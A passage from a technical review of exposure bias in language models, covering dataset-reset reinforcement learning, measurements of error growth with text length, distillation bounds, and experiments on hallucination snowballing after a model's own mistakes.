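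The mixing makes the method conservative. A new policy may be better in most states and worse in a few, and a learner that switched to it completely might spend its time in those few. The estimated gain describes only the states that the old policy visits. With a small α, the learner still mostly visits those states, so the gain mostly holds. Kakade and Langford compute how large α can safely be and prove that every update then improves the average reward from μ. If the maximum reward is 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the algorithm stops after at most 7,200 rounds.

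The number of rounds does not depend on μ, but the quality of the result does. When the algorithm stops with no available average gain above ε, the gap from the real start is at most

ε / (1 − γ)² × (largest ratio of the optimal policy's state distribution to μ)

Here γ is the discount, the factor by which each later reward shrinks, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of *H*. With γ = 0.98 it equals 50. The term 1/(1 − γ) appears once because the lemma adds up a difference at every step, and again because Kakade and Langford average the gain over every state that follows a restart, so the restart states themselves may have as little as a fiftieth of the weight.

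They advise choosing μ from prior knowledge of the states that an optimal policy tends to visit. A collection of good human-written answers provides such knowledge.

### Policy search by dynamic programming

In *Policy search by dynamic programming* (2003), Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues avoid the extra factor of length by assuming a separate starting distribution for each step and training backwards. For a 50-token answer, the learner would first learn to choose token 50 after 49-token prefixes. It would then keep that policy fixed and use it to write token 50 while learning to choose token 49, and so on back to token 1, which follows the prompt alone.

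The learner's later behaviour is already fixed when it practises an early token, so it trains on the reward it will get. Many other RL methods instead pass estimated values back from later steps to earlier ones. Bagnell and colleagues point out that small errors in these estimates can grow, because the learner is drawn to states whose values are overestimated. Running the actual later policies prevents this.

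Their guarantee uses a different measure of coverage. The gap to a reference policy is at most

*H*ε + *H* × (average distance between μ and the reference policy's state distribution)

The distance at each step is the sum, over all states, of the absolute differences in probability. Neither the ratio nor the distance is always the better measure of coverage. Suppose μ spreads its weight evenly over four prefixes and the comparator writes only one of them. The ratio is 4, and the bound of 0.2 from earlier applies. The distance is 1.5 at each step, or 75 over 50 steps, which guarantees nothing about a reward between 0 and 1. Now suppose μ matches the comparator except that it omits one in ten thousand of the comparator's prefixes. The ratio is infinite, but the distance adds only 0.01 to the gap over 50 steps. An infinite coverage coefficient therefore does little harm when the missing prefixes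 are rare. The bare prompt is at the opposite extreme from a rare prefix, since every answer starts with it.

Bagnell and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated walking robot, with starting states taken from the walks of a simpler controller. The learned policy's penalty per step, which combined falling, uneven speed and effort, was 31 per cent lower than that controller's. A learner trained by resets can therefore outperform the source of its prefixes, because it learns from the reward what to do after each reset.

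### From robots to language models

Chang and colleagues adapted these ideas in Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO). They first fit a reward model, then initialize the policy as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. Each training round has three stages.

1. Draw an answer from the dataset, cut it at a random point, and let the current policy finish it. Repeat for many answers.
2. Use the reward model's scores to estimate Q.
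3. Raise the probability of tokens with high estimated Q, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

Uniform random exploration is poorly suited to text because the vocabulary is so large. In the version of policy search by dynamic programming that Krishnamurthy and colleagues analyse, the learner picks its first action after a reset uniformly at random, and the number of rollouts it needs grows with the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, almost every rollout would start with nonsense. In Chang and colleagues' theoretical version, the first token comes from the fine-tuned model half the time and from the current policy the other half, so the learner tries every token that the policy might plausibly write.

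The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the learner's token probabilities and the fine-tuned model's. It keeps the learner close to the kinds of answer that the reward model can judge. The theoretical update has an explicit formula, in which η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty:

new probability ∝ (fine-tuned probability)^(ηλ/(ηλ+1)) × (current probability)^(1/(ηλ+1)) × exp(ηQ/(ηλ+1))

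Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent under both models, with estimated rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 1 and no penalty, the better token rises to 65 per cent in one round. With λ = 1 it rises to 57 per cent, and it never passes 65 per cent in later rounds if the estimates stay the same. With λ = 0.1 it would approach 99.8 per cent over many rounds. A token with zero probability under the fine-tuned model stays at zero whatever its reward.

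Chang and colleagues' main theorem bounds the gap between the comparator and the learner by the sum of three errors. In the table, K is the number of training rounds and r_max is the largest possible total reward.

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model misjudges answers | (√C_TR + √C_SFT) × ε_reward | More preference pairs |
| The estimates of Q are wrong | 2*H* × √C_ST × ε_value | More rollouts in each round |
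| Training stops early, and the penalty holds the learner back | 2*H*^1.5 × r_max × log C_ST / √K + λ*H* × log C_ST | More rounds and a smaller λ |

All three coverage coefficients divide by the fine-tuned model's probability. C_TR is the largest ratio of the comparator's probability of a complete answer to the fine-tuned model's. C_ST is the largest such ratio for a prefix and its next token, over all steps. C_SFT covers the learner, and is the largest ratio for a complete answer between any policy within a certain KL divergence of the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuned model itself. A weaker penalty lets the learner get closer to the comparator but makes C_SFT larger, so the penalty weight λ has to balance the two.

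### Coverage of whole answers

C_TR compares the probabilities of complete answers, which are products of token probabilities. If the comparator gives each token of a 53-token summary 1.5 times the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it, the ratio for the whole summary is 1.5^53, or about 2 billion, and its square root is about 46,000. The theorem would then require more than 200 billion preference pairs, before counting its other constants, to keep this part of the reward-model error below 0.1. The summarisation dataset in Chang and colleagues' experiments has 117,000 training posts.

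For text, C_ST equals C_TR, even though it compares prefixes and single tokens instead of whole answers. In robotics it can be much smaller, because a robot can reach the same position by many routes and the ratio covers all of them together. A text prefix contains its entire history, so there is only one route to it, and at the last step the prefix plus the next token is the complete answer. The simpler bound has nearly the same problem. With *H* = 50 and a coverage coefficient of 4, a comparator that differs from human writers evenly along the answer can make each token only about 3 per cent more likely than they do.

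Whether the coefficient explodes depends on the comparator. A comparator that differs slightly from the fine-tuned model at every token, as a person with a different style would, has an enormous coefficient, but one that writes only the best quarter of the fine-tuned model's answers has a coefficient of at most 4, even for whole answers. For text, the theorem's useful guarantee is that the learner will come close to the better answers that the fine-tuned model already writes occasionally.

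Even with that modest comparator, C_SFT remains a problem. With *H* = 53, a maximum reward of 1, C_ST = 4 and a target gap of 0.1, the settings that Chang and colleagues derive require about a billion rounds and allow the learner a KL divergence of about 2 trillion at each prefix. A learner that always chose a token to which the fine-tuned model gave one chance in a billion would have a divergence of only 21, so this limit does not restrict the learner in practice. C_SFT must then cover a learner that always writes the same improbable answer. If the fine-tuned model gave each of that answer's tokens a probability of one half, the ratio would be about 9 × 10^15. The theorem's guarantee is finite but too weak to be useful at these settings.

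In their appendix, Chang and colleagues partly address this limitation by replacing the probability ratios with coefficients that measure how much the errors of the reward model and the Q estimates can grow when the answers change. A reward model that generalises well might judge a comparator's summaries accurately even though the fine-tuned model would almost never have written them. Chang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the error-based coefficients never exceed the corresponding ratio-based ones, but whether they are small depends on how the networks generalise.

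### Where the theorem and the experiments differ

The theorem's reset prefixes come from the fine-tuned model, while those in the experiments come from people. The policy in the theorem's first round is that same fine-tuned model, so it trains from its own kind of text. Chang and colleagues note that, where resets are impossible, the fine-tuned model could write an opening and the current policy could continue it, which gives the same prefixes as in the theorem. The theorem therefore does not cover the transfer from human prefixes to the model's own, although DR-PO's summaries did beat those of ordinary RL in the experiments.

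The *H* · C · ε argument fills part of this gap, since it holds whoever wrote the prefixes. The rest of the DR-PO proof depends on the fine-tuned model, because the reward model learns from pairs of answers sampled from that model and the penalty measures distance from it. A proof for human resets would need human text to cover the comparator's prefixes, so that the Q estimates are accurate there, and the fine-tuned model to cover the comparator's answers, so that the reward model is accurate on them. A comparator that writes like a person could easily meet the first condition and miss the second by a factor of billions.

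The theorem and the experiments also update the model differently. In the theorem, the formula for new probabilities applies to each prefix separately, so an improvement after one prefix doesn't affect the others. A developer could in principle do this by storing the Q estimates from every round and combining them whenever the model chooses a token, but this would be impractical for a billion rounds. In the experiments, Chang and colleagues instead used PPO to train adapters (small sets of added weights) on a network with 2.8 billion parameters. All prefixes share those weights, so a change that improves the continuation of a human-written opening also alters what the model writes after the bare prompt, and may make it better or worse.

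Conservative policy iteration has the same difficulty because its mixture requires the learner to keep every earlier policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that the method still has no version that works with function approximators such as neural networks and keeps its guarantee of improvement at every step.

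## Does the gap grow with length? The measurements

The theorems barely constrain the size of exposure bias. Under the imitation-learning bound, a model's total error on its own text may grow in proportion to the length of the text or to the square of that length, and the guarantees for dataset resets hold however large the next-token gap is. Two groups measured the gap by length in small models and disagreed about whether it grows. He and colleagues (posted 2019, published 2021) found a gap of about 1 per cent that did not grow. Arora and colleagues found excess error of 25 to 70 per cent that grew steadily with length. Work on distillation has since given researchers a target they can compute exactly.

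### Swapping the prefix

If exposure bias matters, a model should write better text after a human-written prefix than after one of its own. To test this directly, He et al. took a 20-token prompt from the start of a Wikipedia article and added a longer prefix, which came either from the same article or from the model. In both cases, the model then wrote the next stretch of text. Other researchers had earlier tried to measure exposure bias by comparing a model's results on its training text with its results on unseen text. He et al. object that this comparison measures how well the model generalises, not how its own prefixes affect what it writes next.

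Tianxing He and colleagues began by reading samples. One prompt was the opening of a biography of Frank Headlam, an air force officer. After 100 more tokens of the real article, the model wrote plausibly about his squadron and his promotion. After 100 tokens of its own text instead, it wrote just as fluently about his work as a flying instructor. When the researchers shuffled the words of the human prefix, the model still produced a readable passage about Headlam and his wing. After a prefix of random words, it wrote a roughly grammatical news item about an unrelated politician. They use the term self-recovery for a model's return to normal output after a damaged prefix.

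They turned the comparison into a ratio, EB-M (the M stands for "marginal"):

EB-M = (score of the text after human prefixes) / (score of the text after the model's own prefixes)

A value above 1 means that human prefixes help. They used five automatic scores, including BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in the model's text also occur in a set of real texts. Backward BLEU measures how many of the real texts' sequences also occur in the model's text, so it drops when the model's text lacks variety.

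According to the earlier draft by He and colleagues, their main model was a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries a memory of earlier text segments. They trained it on half of WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and used the other half as the real texts for scoring. In each of ten runs they scored 10,000 continuations of 20 tokens.

In the published version, the ratio stays between 0.998 and 1.010 for every score and every prefix length from 20 to 100 tokens. Four of the five scores show no clear trend, but the ratio for backward BLEU rises from 1.002 at 20 tokens to 1.010 at 100, which is more than the spread between runs (0.002 to 0.004). He and colleagues conclude that the distortion does not build up, and a change of less than one percentage point is indeed tiny. But a straight line through the backward BLEU ratios would reach about 1.5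 at 5,000 tokens, and a 100-token test cannot show whether the rise continues or flattens.

BLEU is also insensitive to damage in the prefix. When He et al. replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in human prefixes with random ones, the BLEU score of the continuations fell by only about 10 per cent. Shuffling the whole prefix gave ratios of 1.06 at 20 tokens and 1.10 at 60. BLEU will therefore hardly change in response to the subtler faults in a model's own prefix.

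### Comparing next-token probabilities

EB-M has another weakness, which He and colleagues point out themselves. It ignores whether the new text fits the prefix, so a fluent paragraph about the wrong person costs nothing. Their other measure, EB-C (for "conditional"), looks at a single next token:

EB-C = (average distance between model and source on the model's prefixes) / (average distance on the source's prefixes)

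The distance measures how much two next-token distributions differ after the same prefix. One version uses total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The other uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Both have a fixed maximum, unlike the log-ratio loss that Arora and colleagues use.

Computing EB-C requires the source's probabilities, which are unknown for human writers. He et al. therefore used a model as the source, which makes its probabilities correct by definition. They generated a training set about as large as the original with a 16-layer Transformer-XL, trained a new 4-layer model on it, and measured how far the small model diverged from the large one.

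| Prefix length in tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen-Shannon | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |

The spread between runs is about 0.01, so the total-variation values are hard to distinguish from 1. The Jensen-Shannon values are slightly above 1 and, if anything, fall with length.

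With shuffled human prefixes, the Jensen-Shannon ratio in the draft is between 1.87 and 1.89 at every length from 20 to 60. By this measure, the model's own prefixes do 1 to 3 per cent as much damage as shuffling. The shuffled result also shows that the ratio could have risen much higher.

He et al. also checked EB-C on two models trained by adversarial methods, in which a model trains on its own prefixes and learns to write text that a second network cannot tell from real text. ScratchGAN, which uses no teacher forcing, mostly scored below 1, meaning it did better on its own prefixes than on the source's. RankGAN, which starts from a teacher-forced model, scored slightly above 1. The ratio therefore moves as expected when the training prefixes change. However, ScratchGAN's developers reported that its text was still worse overall. A low ratio does not indicate quality, since a model that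 ignored all context would have no exposure bias.

He and colleagues also give a reason to expect a small gap. Suppose texts have two letters, and the source writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. A model opens with A 90 per cent of the time. After A it writes another A with probability 0.9, and after B it matches the source, giving each letter probability 0.5. (The probabilities printed in the draft do not produce its stated results, but these do.) The model's distance from the source is 0.4 after A and zero after B. This distance averages 0.2 over the source's openings and 0.36 over the model's, so EB-C is 0.36/0.2, or 1.8. They argue that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce this model. If it has learned to continue B better than A, B was presumably more common in training, so the model should also open with B more often.

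This argument does not account for models that spread their probability too evenly. The source may open with B 10 per cent of the time while the model does so 30 per cent of the time, because it has not fully learned how rare B is. The model then produces B too often and has had little training in how to continue from it, and these two conditions are enough to cause exposure bias.

### The recovery gap and the human raters

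To see how quickly a model recovers, He and colleagues shuffled a human prefix, let the model write a gap of varying length, and scored only the 20 tokens after the gap. They compared those tokens with text that followed an intact human prefix of the same total length. The ratio dropped strongly as the gap grew, so the model's output moved back towards normal as it wrote. EB-C showed the same pattern.

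In the worst case of Ross and Bagnell's proof, one mistake spoils everything after it, and that did not happen here. However, the text recovered only in fluency and in agreement with another language model. By that standard, the passage about the politician is a partial recovery, even though it has nothing to do with Headlam. These measures don't show whether a model can recover from a wrong fact or a wrong step of reasoning.

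He and colleagues also had 130 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate 20-token continuations from 0 to 5. Each setting had 250 pairs of context and continuation, with five ratings per pair. Raters scored the quality of the continuation before they saw the context, so that faults in the context would not affect that score. They then scored how well the continuation fit the context.

| Prefix length | Quality, human prefix | Quality, model prefix | Consistency, human prefix | Consistency, model prefix |
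|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The gaps do not grow with length, but the ratings are noisy. Average quality after human prefixes changed by 0.37 between 20 and 40 tokens, so the raters could easily have missed a gap that widened by 0.05. The consistency gap of about 0.12 may also reflect the quality of the prefixes, since a poor prefix is harder to continue consistently.

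### Accumulated error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tested longer text. They gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 WikiText-103 passages and let it continue up to a length of 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the human writer, they used a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on WikiText-103. The loss at each position is the average log-ratio of this reference model's probability for the next token to the generating model's.

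Let ε be GPT-2's average loss per token on human prefixes, and let R be its total loss over *H* tokens on its own prefixes. They define

accumulated error = R / ε

excess error = 100 × (R − *H*ε) / (*H*ε)

If the model did as well on its own prefixes as on human-written ones, accumulated error would equal *H* and excess error would be zero. Arora and colleagues report that accumulated error grows near-quadratically with length and that excess error grows nearly linearly.

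The two descriptions agree, but "near-quadratic" suggests faster growth than the numbers show. Excess error under greedy decoding is 61 per cent, although a chart caption in the same paper puts it above 70. If excess error rose linearly from zero to 61 per cent at 512 tokens, accumulated error would be about 334 at 256 tokens and 824 at 512. Doubling the length would then multiply it by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. The bound allows at most *H*², or about 262,000. GPT-2 is therefore close to the bottom of the permitted range, although the quadratic part would dominate if this linear rise continued for thousands of tokens.

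The decoding method makes a large difference.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five best partial texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the smallest set of tokens with 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
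| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scores 0.03 for repetition. Since ε is measured only on human prefixes, it is the same in every row, and the differences must come from the prefixes each method produces. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the text from drifting into regions where the model does badly. They also conclude that the model and its training play no part in the poor text, but this does not follow, since GPT-2 loops under greedy decoding because of the probabilities it learned, and a model trained differently might not.

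Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, misses this kind of error because it measures loss only on human text. Its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with ε (0.9997) because the two differ only by a constant, but its correlation with the loss per token on the model's own text was 0.40.

### Why the two results differ

| | He and colleagues, EB-M | He and colleagues, EB-C | Arora and colleagues |
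|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 16-layer Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia | 4-layer Transformer-XL, trained on another model's text | GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
| Stand-in for truth | Real Wikipedia text | The model that wrote the training text | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Length | Prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens | Prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens | Up to 512 tokens |
| Decoding | Mainly plain sampling | Plain sampling | Six methods |
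| Measure | Mostly overlap with real text | Bounded distance at one position | Unbounded log-ratio, summed over positions |
| Gap | 0 to 1% | 0 to 3% | 25 to 70% |
| Growth with length | Slight, in one score of five | None | Close to a straight line |

The choice of decoding method explains part of the disagreement. Greedy decoding and beam search gave the highest figures and by far the most repetition. But plain sampling, the main method He and colleagues used, still gives 39 per cent in GPT-2.

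Length explains more of the difference between the two studies. If excess error rose in a straight line from zero to 39 per cent at 512 tokens, it would be about 8 per cent over the first 100 tokens. That is an average over those tokens, whereas EB-C measures the gap at one position. If the average grows in proportion to length, the gap at the last position is twice the average, or about 15 per cent at token 100. He and colleagues found 0.9 per cent there with Jensen-Shannon and zero with total variation. The two studies would therefore disagree even at the same length and with the same decoding.

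The choice of loss also affects the measured growth. When two distributions are close, the log-ratio loss and the Jensen-Shannon divergence both grow with the square of their difference, so a 39 per cent rise in one should appear as roughly 39 per cent in the other, and as about 18 per cent in total variation. When the distributions are far apart, Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation flatten out because they are bounded, while the log-ratio loss keeps rising. For example, if the reference gives a token a probability of 2 per cent and the model's probability for it falls from 0.02 per cent to 0.0002 per cent, the log-ratio loss increases by 0.09 but total variation barely changes.

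Both groups report relative figures, so the base also matters. The small model in the EB-C experiment imitated the model it learned from poorly. He et al. report a perplexity of 84 for the small model on real Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the model it learned from, which is an extra loss of about 1.25 nats per token. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned GPT-2 are presumably much closer to each other. If a model's own prefixes added 0.05 to the loss in both experiments, that would be a 4 per cent increase on a base of 1.25 and a 50 per cent increase on a base of 0.1.

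The most serious difference is the reference model. Arora and colleagues did not train GPT-2 on the Wikipedia collection, but the reference model was trained on it. The human prefixes therefore come from outside GPT-2's training source. As GPT-2 continues a Wikipedia opening, its text may drift towards the ordinary web prose it was trained on. The reference model would give that prose lower probability than Wikipedia text, so the loss would rise with length even if every sentence GPT-2 wrote were good.

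The reference is also a small language model, and Wikipedia contains nothing like 400 tokens of looping text, so its predictions after such text are a poor guide to what a person would write. The measured error is too small if the reference continues the loop, as GPT-2 does, and may be too large if it doesn't. This weakness may explain why excess error falls from 39 to 25 per cent when sampling is flattened with a temperature of 1.2, even though the text becomes stranger. Both models may spread their probability widely after strange text, which makes their predictions look alike.

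The evidence for a small gap at 100 tokens is therefore fairly good, at least when one model imitates another. GPT-2's loss against its reference grew up to 512 tokens, but it is unclear how much of that growth is due to exposure bias.

### Distillation, where the target is known

In distillation, the target is the teacher's next-token probabilities. Researchers can compute these after any prefix, including one the student generated, so they don't need a stand-in for a human writer. The comparison measures only how well the student matches the teacher, which is less useful after prefixes where the teacher also predicts poorly.

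Wang and colleagues, who compute the gap this way, found that mixing sampled teacher tokens into the full-probability targets lowered exposure bias but worsened the training fit, both in their 3-billion-parameter student and in smaller ones from the Llama and Gemma families. Training on sampled tokens and training on full probabilities would lead to the same student with unlimited data, but when data is limited and the student is small, full probabilities produce a flatter student than sampled tokens do. A flatter student gives more probability to tokens the teacher would avoid, and then has to continue from prefixes it rarely saw in training. He and colleagues' argument about the letters A and B leaves out this route to exposure bias.

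Wang and colleagues give their numbers for large models only in charts, but they also ran an experiment in which they could compute everything exactly. They wrote scripts that generate artificial dialogues, maths solutions and programs, 35 to 47 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The scripts put 94 to 98 per cent of the probability on one token at decisive points, such as an operator, and spread it over eight equivalent choices at flexible points. They trained small student models on 4,000 examples in each domain.

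Students that learned from full probabilities had an exposure bias of 0.17 in dialogue, 0.15 in maths and 0.08 in code, compared with 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 for students that learned from sampled tokens. Students that learned from a mixture of the two had the least bias in all three, but in code the margin was only 0.0001. In maths and code, Wang and colleagues also chose the mixing weight by measuring exposure bias on validation data, which favours the mixture. The dialogue result is cleaner because they chose the weight by the training-style loss, and the mixture still had about a quarter less bias than sampled tokens alone.

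In these experiments the sharper students had less bias, while in GPT-2 the sharpest decoding methods had the most. The two results are compatible. Where the teacher gives an operator a probability of 98 per cent, a student that gives it 90 per cent goes wrong five times as often, so sharpening helps. In open-ended prose the next word is uncertain, and always choosing the most probable one produces text unlike anything in the training data.

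### What the distillation bound assumes

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on exposure bias. They first define the sensitivity κ of a token at a prefix. Force the teacher to write that token, let the teacher carry on, and add up how much higher the student's loss is over the rest of the text than after the teacher's usual choices. The bound is

exposure bias ≤ average over the teacher's prefixes of [Σ κ × |difference in probability| + C₂ × (Σ |difference in probability|)²]

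where both sums run over the vocabulary and each difference is between student and teacher. If a wrong minus sign raises the student's later loss by 3, and the student gives it 2 percentage points more probability than the teacher does, that token adds 0.06 at that prefix.

The proof assumes that κ is never negative. But κ is defined so that it averages to zero over the teacher's own choices, so it must be negative somewhere unless it is zero everywhere. The bound still holds with the absolute value of κ, which is the quantity Wang and colleagues report in their artificial domains.

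The proof also assumes that the student never writes a prefix more than C times as often as the teacher does. This requires the teacher to cover the student's prefixes, whereas the theory of dataset resets requires the dataset to cover only the comparator's prefixes, not the learner's. Exposure bias should be worst when the student writes things the teacher almost never would, and in those cases C is enormous. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that distillation keeps the student close to its teacher.

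The constant C₂ is a bigger obstacle. Following the proof through gives

C₂ = L × C × *H*(*H* − 1) / (2β²)

where L is the largest possible loss at a prefix and β is the smallest probability that any token may have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, β is at most 1/50,000. For *H* = 500, C₂ is then more than 300 trillion times L × C, so the second term swamps the first unless student and teacher are almost identical. The bound helps to explain which tokens matter, but it puts no useful limit on the bias of a real model.

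### Training on the student's own prefixes

On-policy distillation changes the prefixes instead of the target. The student writes some of the training text, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at every prefix. This is DAgger with a model as the expert, so no person has to label unfinished answers. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the student wrote about 30 per cent of the training text. The table gives average benchmark scores.

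| Teacher and student | Teacher's prefixes, full probabilities | Teacher's prefixes, mixed targets | Some student prefixes, full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 to 3 billion parameters | 51.9 | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama, 8 to 1 billion | 23.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 to 1.5 billion | 53.1 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 to 1.3 billion | 46.8 | 48.0 | 49.5 |

The first and last columns use the same kind of target but differ in who wrote the prefixes. Adding student-written prefixes raised the score by 0.9 to 4.1 points, with the largest gain for the weakest student. This is the most direct evidence here that the source of the prefixes affects what a model can do, but it is not conclusive. A student that keeps writing new text also trains on more varied text than a fixed dataset provides, which might help on its own.

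On-policy distillation scored higher than mixed targets in the last three pairs. Wang and colleagues present their mixed targets as better, but their main comparison uses the Qwen2.5 pair in the first row. Mixed targets were faster, though. A training step took about 15 seconds with them and 148 seconds with on-policy distillation, which requires the student to write its text one token at a time. Combining the two methods added another 0.3 to 0.7 points in the last three pairs.

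Wang and colleagues average exposure bias over all positions, so their results do not show whether it grows with length. The curves by length come from a 4-layer and a 16-layer Transformer-XL and a small GPT-2, over at most 512 tokens, while current models write answers many thousands of tokens long. If the trends continued to 5,000 tokens, excess error would reach about 380 per cent on the straight line for plain sampling in GPT-2, but would stay near 1 per cent on the flat line from He and colleagues. On-policy distillation already computes the student's loss at every position, on both the student's own prefixes and the teacher's. Grouping those losses by position would show which trend a modern student follows.

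## Do models recover from mistakes in their own text?

Measurements of exposure bias average a model's loss over many tokens, which can hide the few mistakes that determine an answer, such as a wrong sign early in a derivation. The key-token argument starts from the same observation. He and colleagues found that models returned to fluent prose after a shuffled prefix, but a model can write fluently and still keep a wrong sign throughout a derivation.

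Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, write long factual answers and compared their next-token probabilities with those of a 14-billion-parameter model. The gap between the two sets of probabilities jumped at the first claim that a fact-check could not support, then halved within 3 to 5 tokens. Yet the next claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported as a claim that followed a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of an unsupported claim was about 29 per cent after a supported claim and about 50 per cent after an unsupported one.

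This pattern doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Chakrabarti got the same pattern when he kept only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which removes topics where a model gets everything wrong. But neighbouring claims within an answer often concern the same obscure detail, so a model that gets one wrong would probably get the other wrong anyway. To test whether the first error causes the second, an experimenter has to change the earlier text and see what the model writes next.

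### Snowballing

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. They used 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 per cent of the time, before working through any of the steps. ChatGPT got 40 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4 got 17 per cent.

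After giving a wrong answer, the models always justified it. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. In a new session, it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. When asked in a new session, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads a model to write further falsehoods that it would otherwise reject.

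The percentages probably overstate how well the models could recognise their own false claims. Every claim in the second session was false, so a model biased towards answering "No" would have scored well even if it could not judge claims about factors or senators. The prompt "Let's think step by step" cut errors to zero on the senator questions and to at most 30 per cent on the flight questions, but about 95 per cent of GPT-4's remaining errors were snowballed.

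A model's failure to recover from its own mistake has at least three possible explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | If someone asks about the false claim separately | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It gets the claim wrong again | More knowledge, but not a change of wording |
| The model stays consistent with what it has written | It gets the claim right | Replacing the false statement with the true one |
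| The prefix is unlike the model's training text | It gets the claim right | Cues or training that make corrections familiar |

Only the last of these is exposure bias in the strict sense. People also rarely contradict themselves in print, so a model that imitated human writers perfectly, and therefore had no exposure bias, might still justify a wrong opening.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

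Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, turned the snowballing study into an intervention experiment. They gave 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with little-known answers, to three models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B (which writes out its reasoning before it answers) and ALLaM-2-7B. Of the 600 responses, 128 stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. After dropping 17 in which the model hedged or refused, they had 111 answers, 72 of them from ALLaM-2-7B.

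When asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp, GPT-OSS named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. Sadi and colleagues cut the answer off at the name, replaced that name with another, and let the model continue.

| Arm | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | The question | 92.5% had a later error |
| Correct fact | Its own answer up to the wrong fact, then the right one (Ichisuke Fujioka) | 48.1% had a later error |
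| Another wrong fact | Its own answer up to the wrong fact, then a different wrong one (Shoichi Tanaka) | About as few later errors as with the correct fact |
| Question alone | The question in new words, with no earlier answer | 2 of 111 correct |

A later error is a claim, made after the replaced fact, that the reference material contradicts or does not support. An answer in the wrong-fact arm can therefore have no later errors even though its main fact is false. Two annotators counted later errors without knowing which arm each answer came from, and they agreed closely. The fall from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent excludes five answers in which the model refused to continue. The average number of later errors also fell, from 1.70 to 0.75 per answer. The median continuation was 28 or 29 words in every arm, so the answers did not just get shorter.

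Sadi and colleagues made three predictions before scoring. They expected the correct fact to cut later errors by at least 20 points, and it cut them by 44. They also expected it to work better than another wrong fact, but it didn't. On the 97 items where the model continued in both arms, 54.6 per cent of answers had no later error after the correct fact, compared with 60.8 per cent after the wrong one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A rough 95 per cent interval puts the correct fact anywhere from 5 points better to 18 points worse, which rules out a large benefit from using the correct fact. Finally, they expected models to answer correctly in isolation wherever the correct fact had removed the later errors, but this happened in 1 of 50 cases.

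The models did not correct their mistakes in any of the 111 original answers, including the 21 from Qwen3.6, which reasons before answering. This is partly due to how the answers were selected, because the sample could include only answers that built on their mistake. Any error that Qwen3.6 caught while reasoning would also not have appeared in its answer.

Selection also makes the 44-point fall hard to interpret. The original answers were included because they contained later errors, so almost any fresh continuation would look better, even if the replaced fact had no influence. Sadi and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that some of the later errors may be independent inventions that the model happens to produce less often after a new prefix. They did not test this by keeping the original wrong fact and sampling several new continuations from it. If those continuations had errors about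 half the time, commitment would not explain the fall.

Sadi and colleagues call the fall "the behavioural signature of commitment under exposure bias", but it is weak evidence for exposure bias. If models went wrong because a false statement had put them on a prefix unlike their training text, a second false statement should have done about as much damage as the first, and the true one should have removed the damage. Both statements removed the same amount of it. Nearly half the answers also contained a later error after the correct fact, the closest this design comes to a human-written prefix. In the formula from the first section, most of that loss would also occur on good prefixes.

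A simpler explanation is that the models got only 2 of the 111 facts right when asked about them in isolation, so they probably could not distinguish a true name from an invented one. Zhang and colleagues chose questions whose parts the models could answer separately, so staying consistent with an earlier mistake could suppress a correct answer. Both studies may be right about the questions they used. As Sadi and colleagues point out, a fair test of snowballing would repeat the replacement experiment on facts that each model gets right in isolation.

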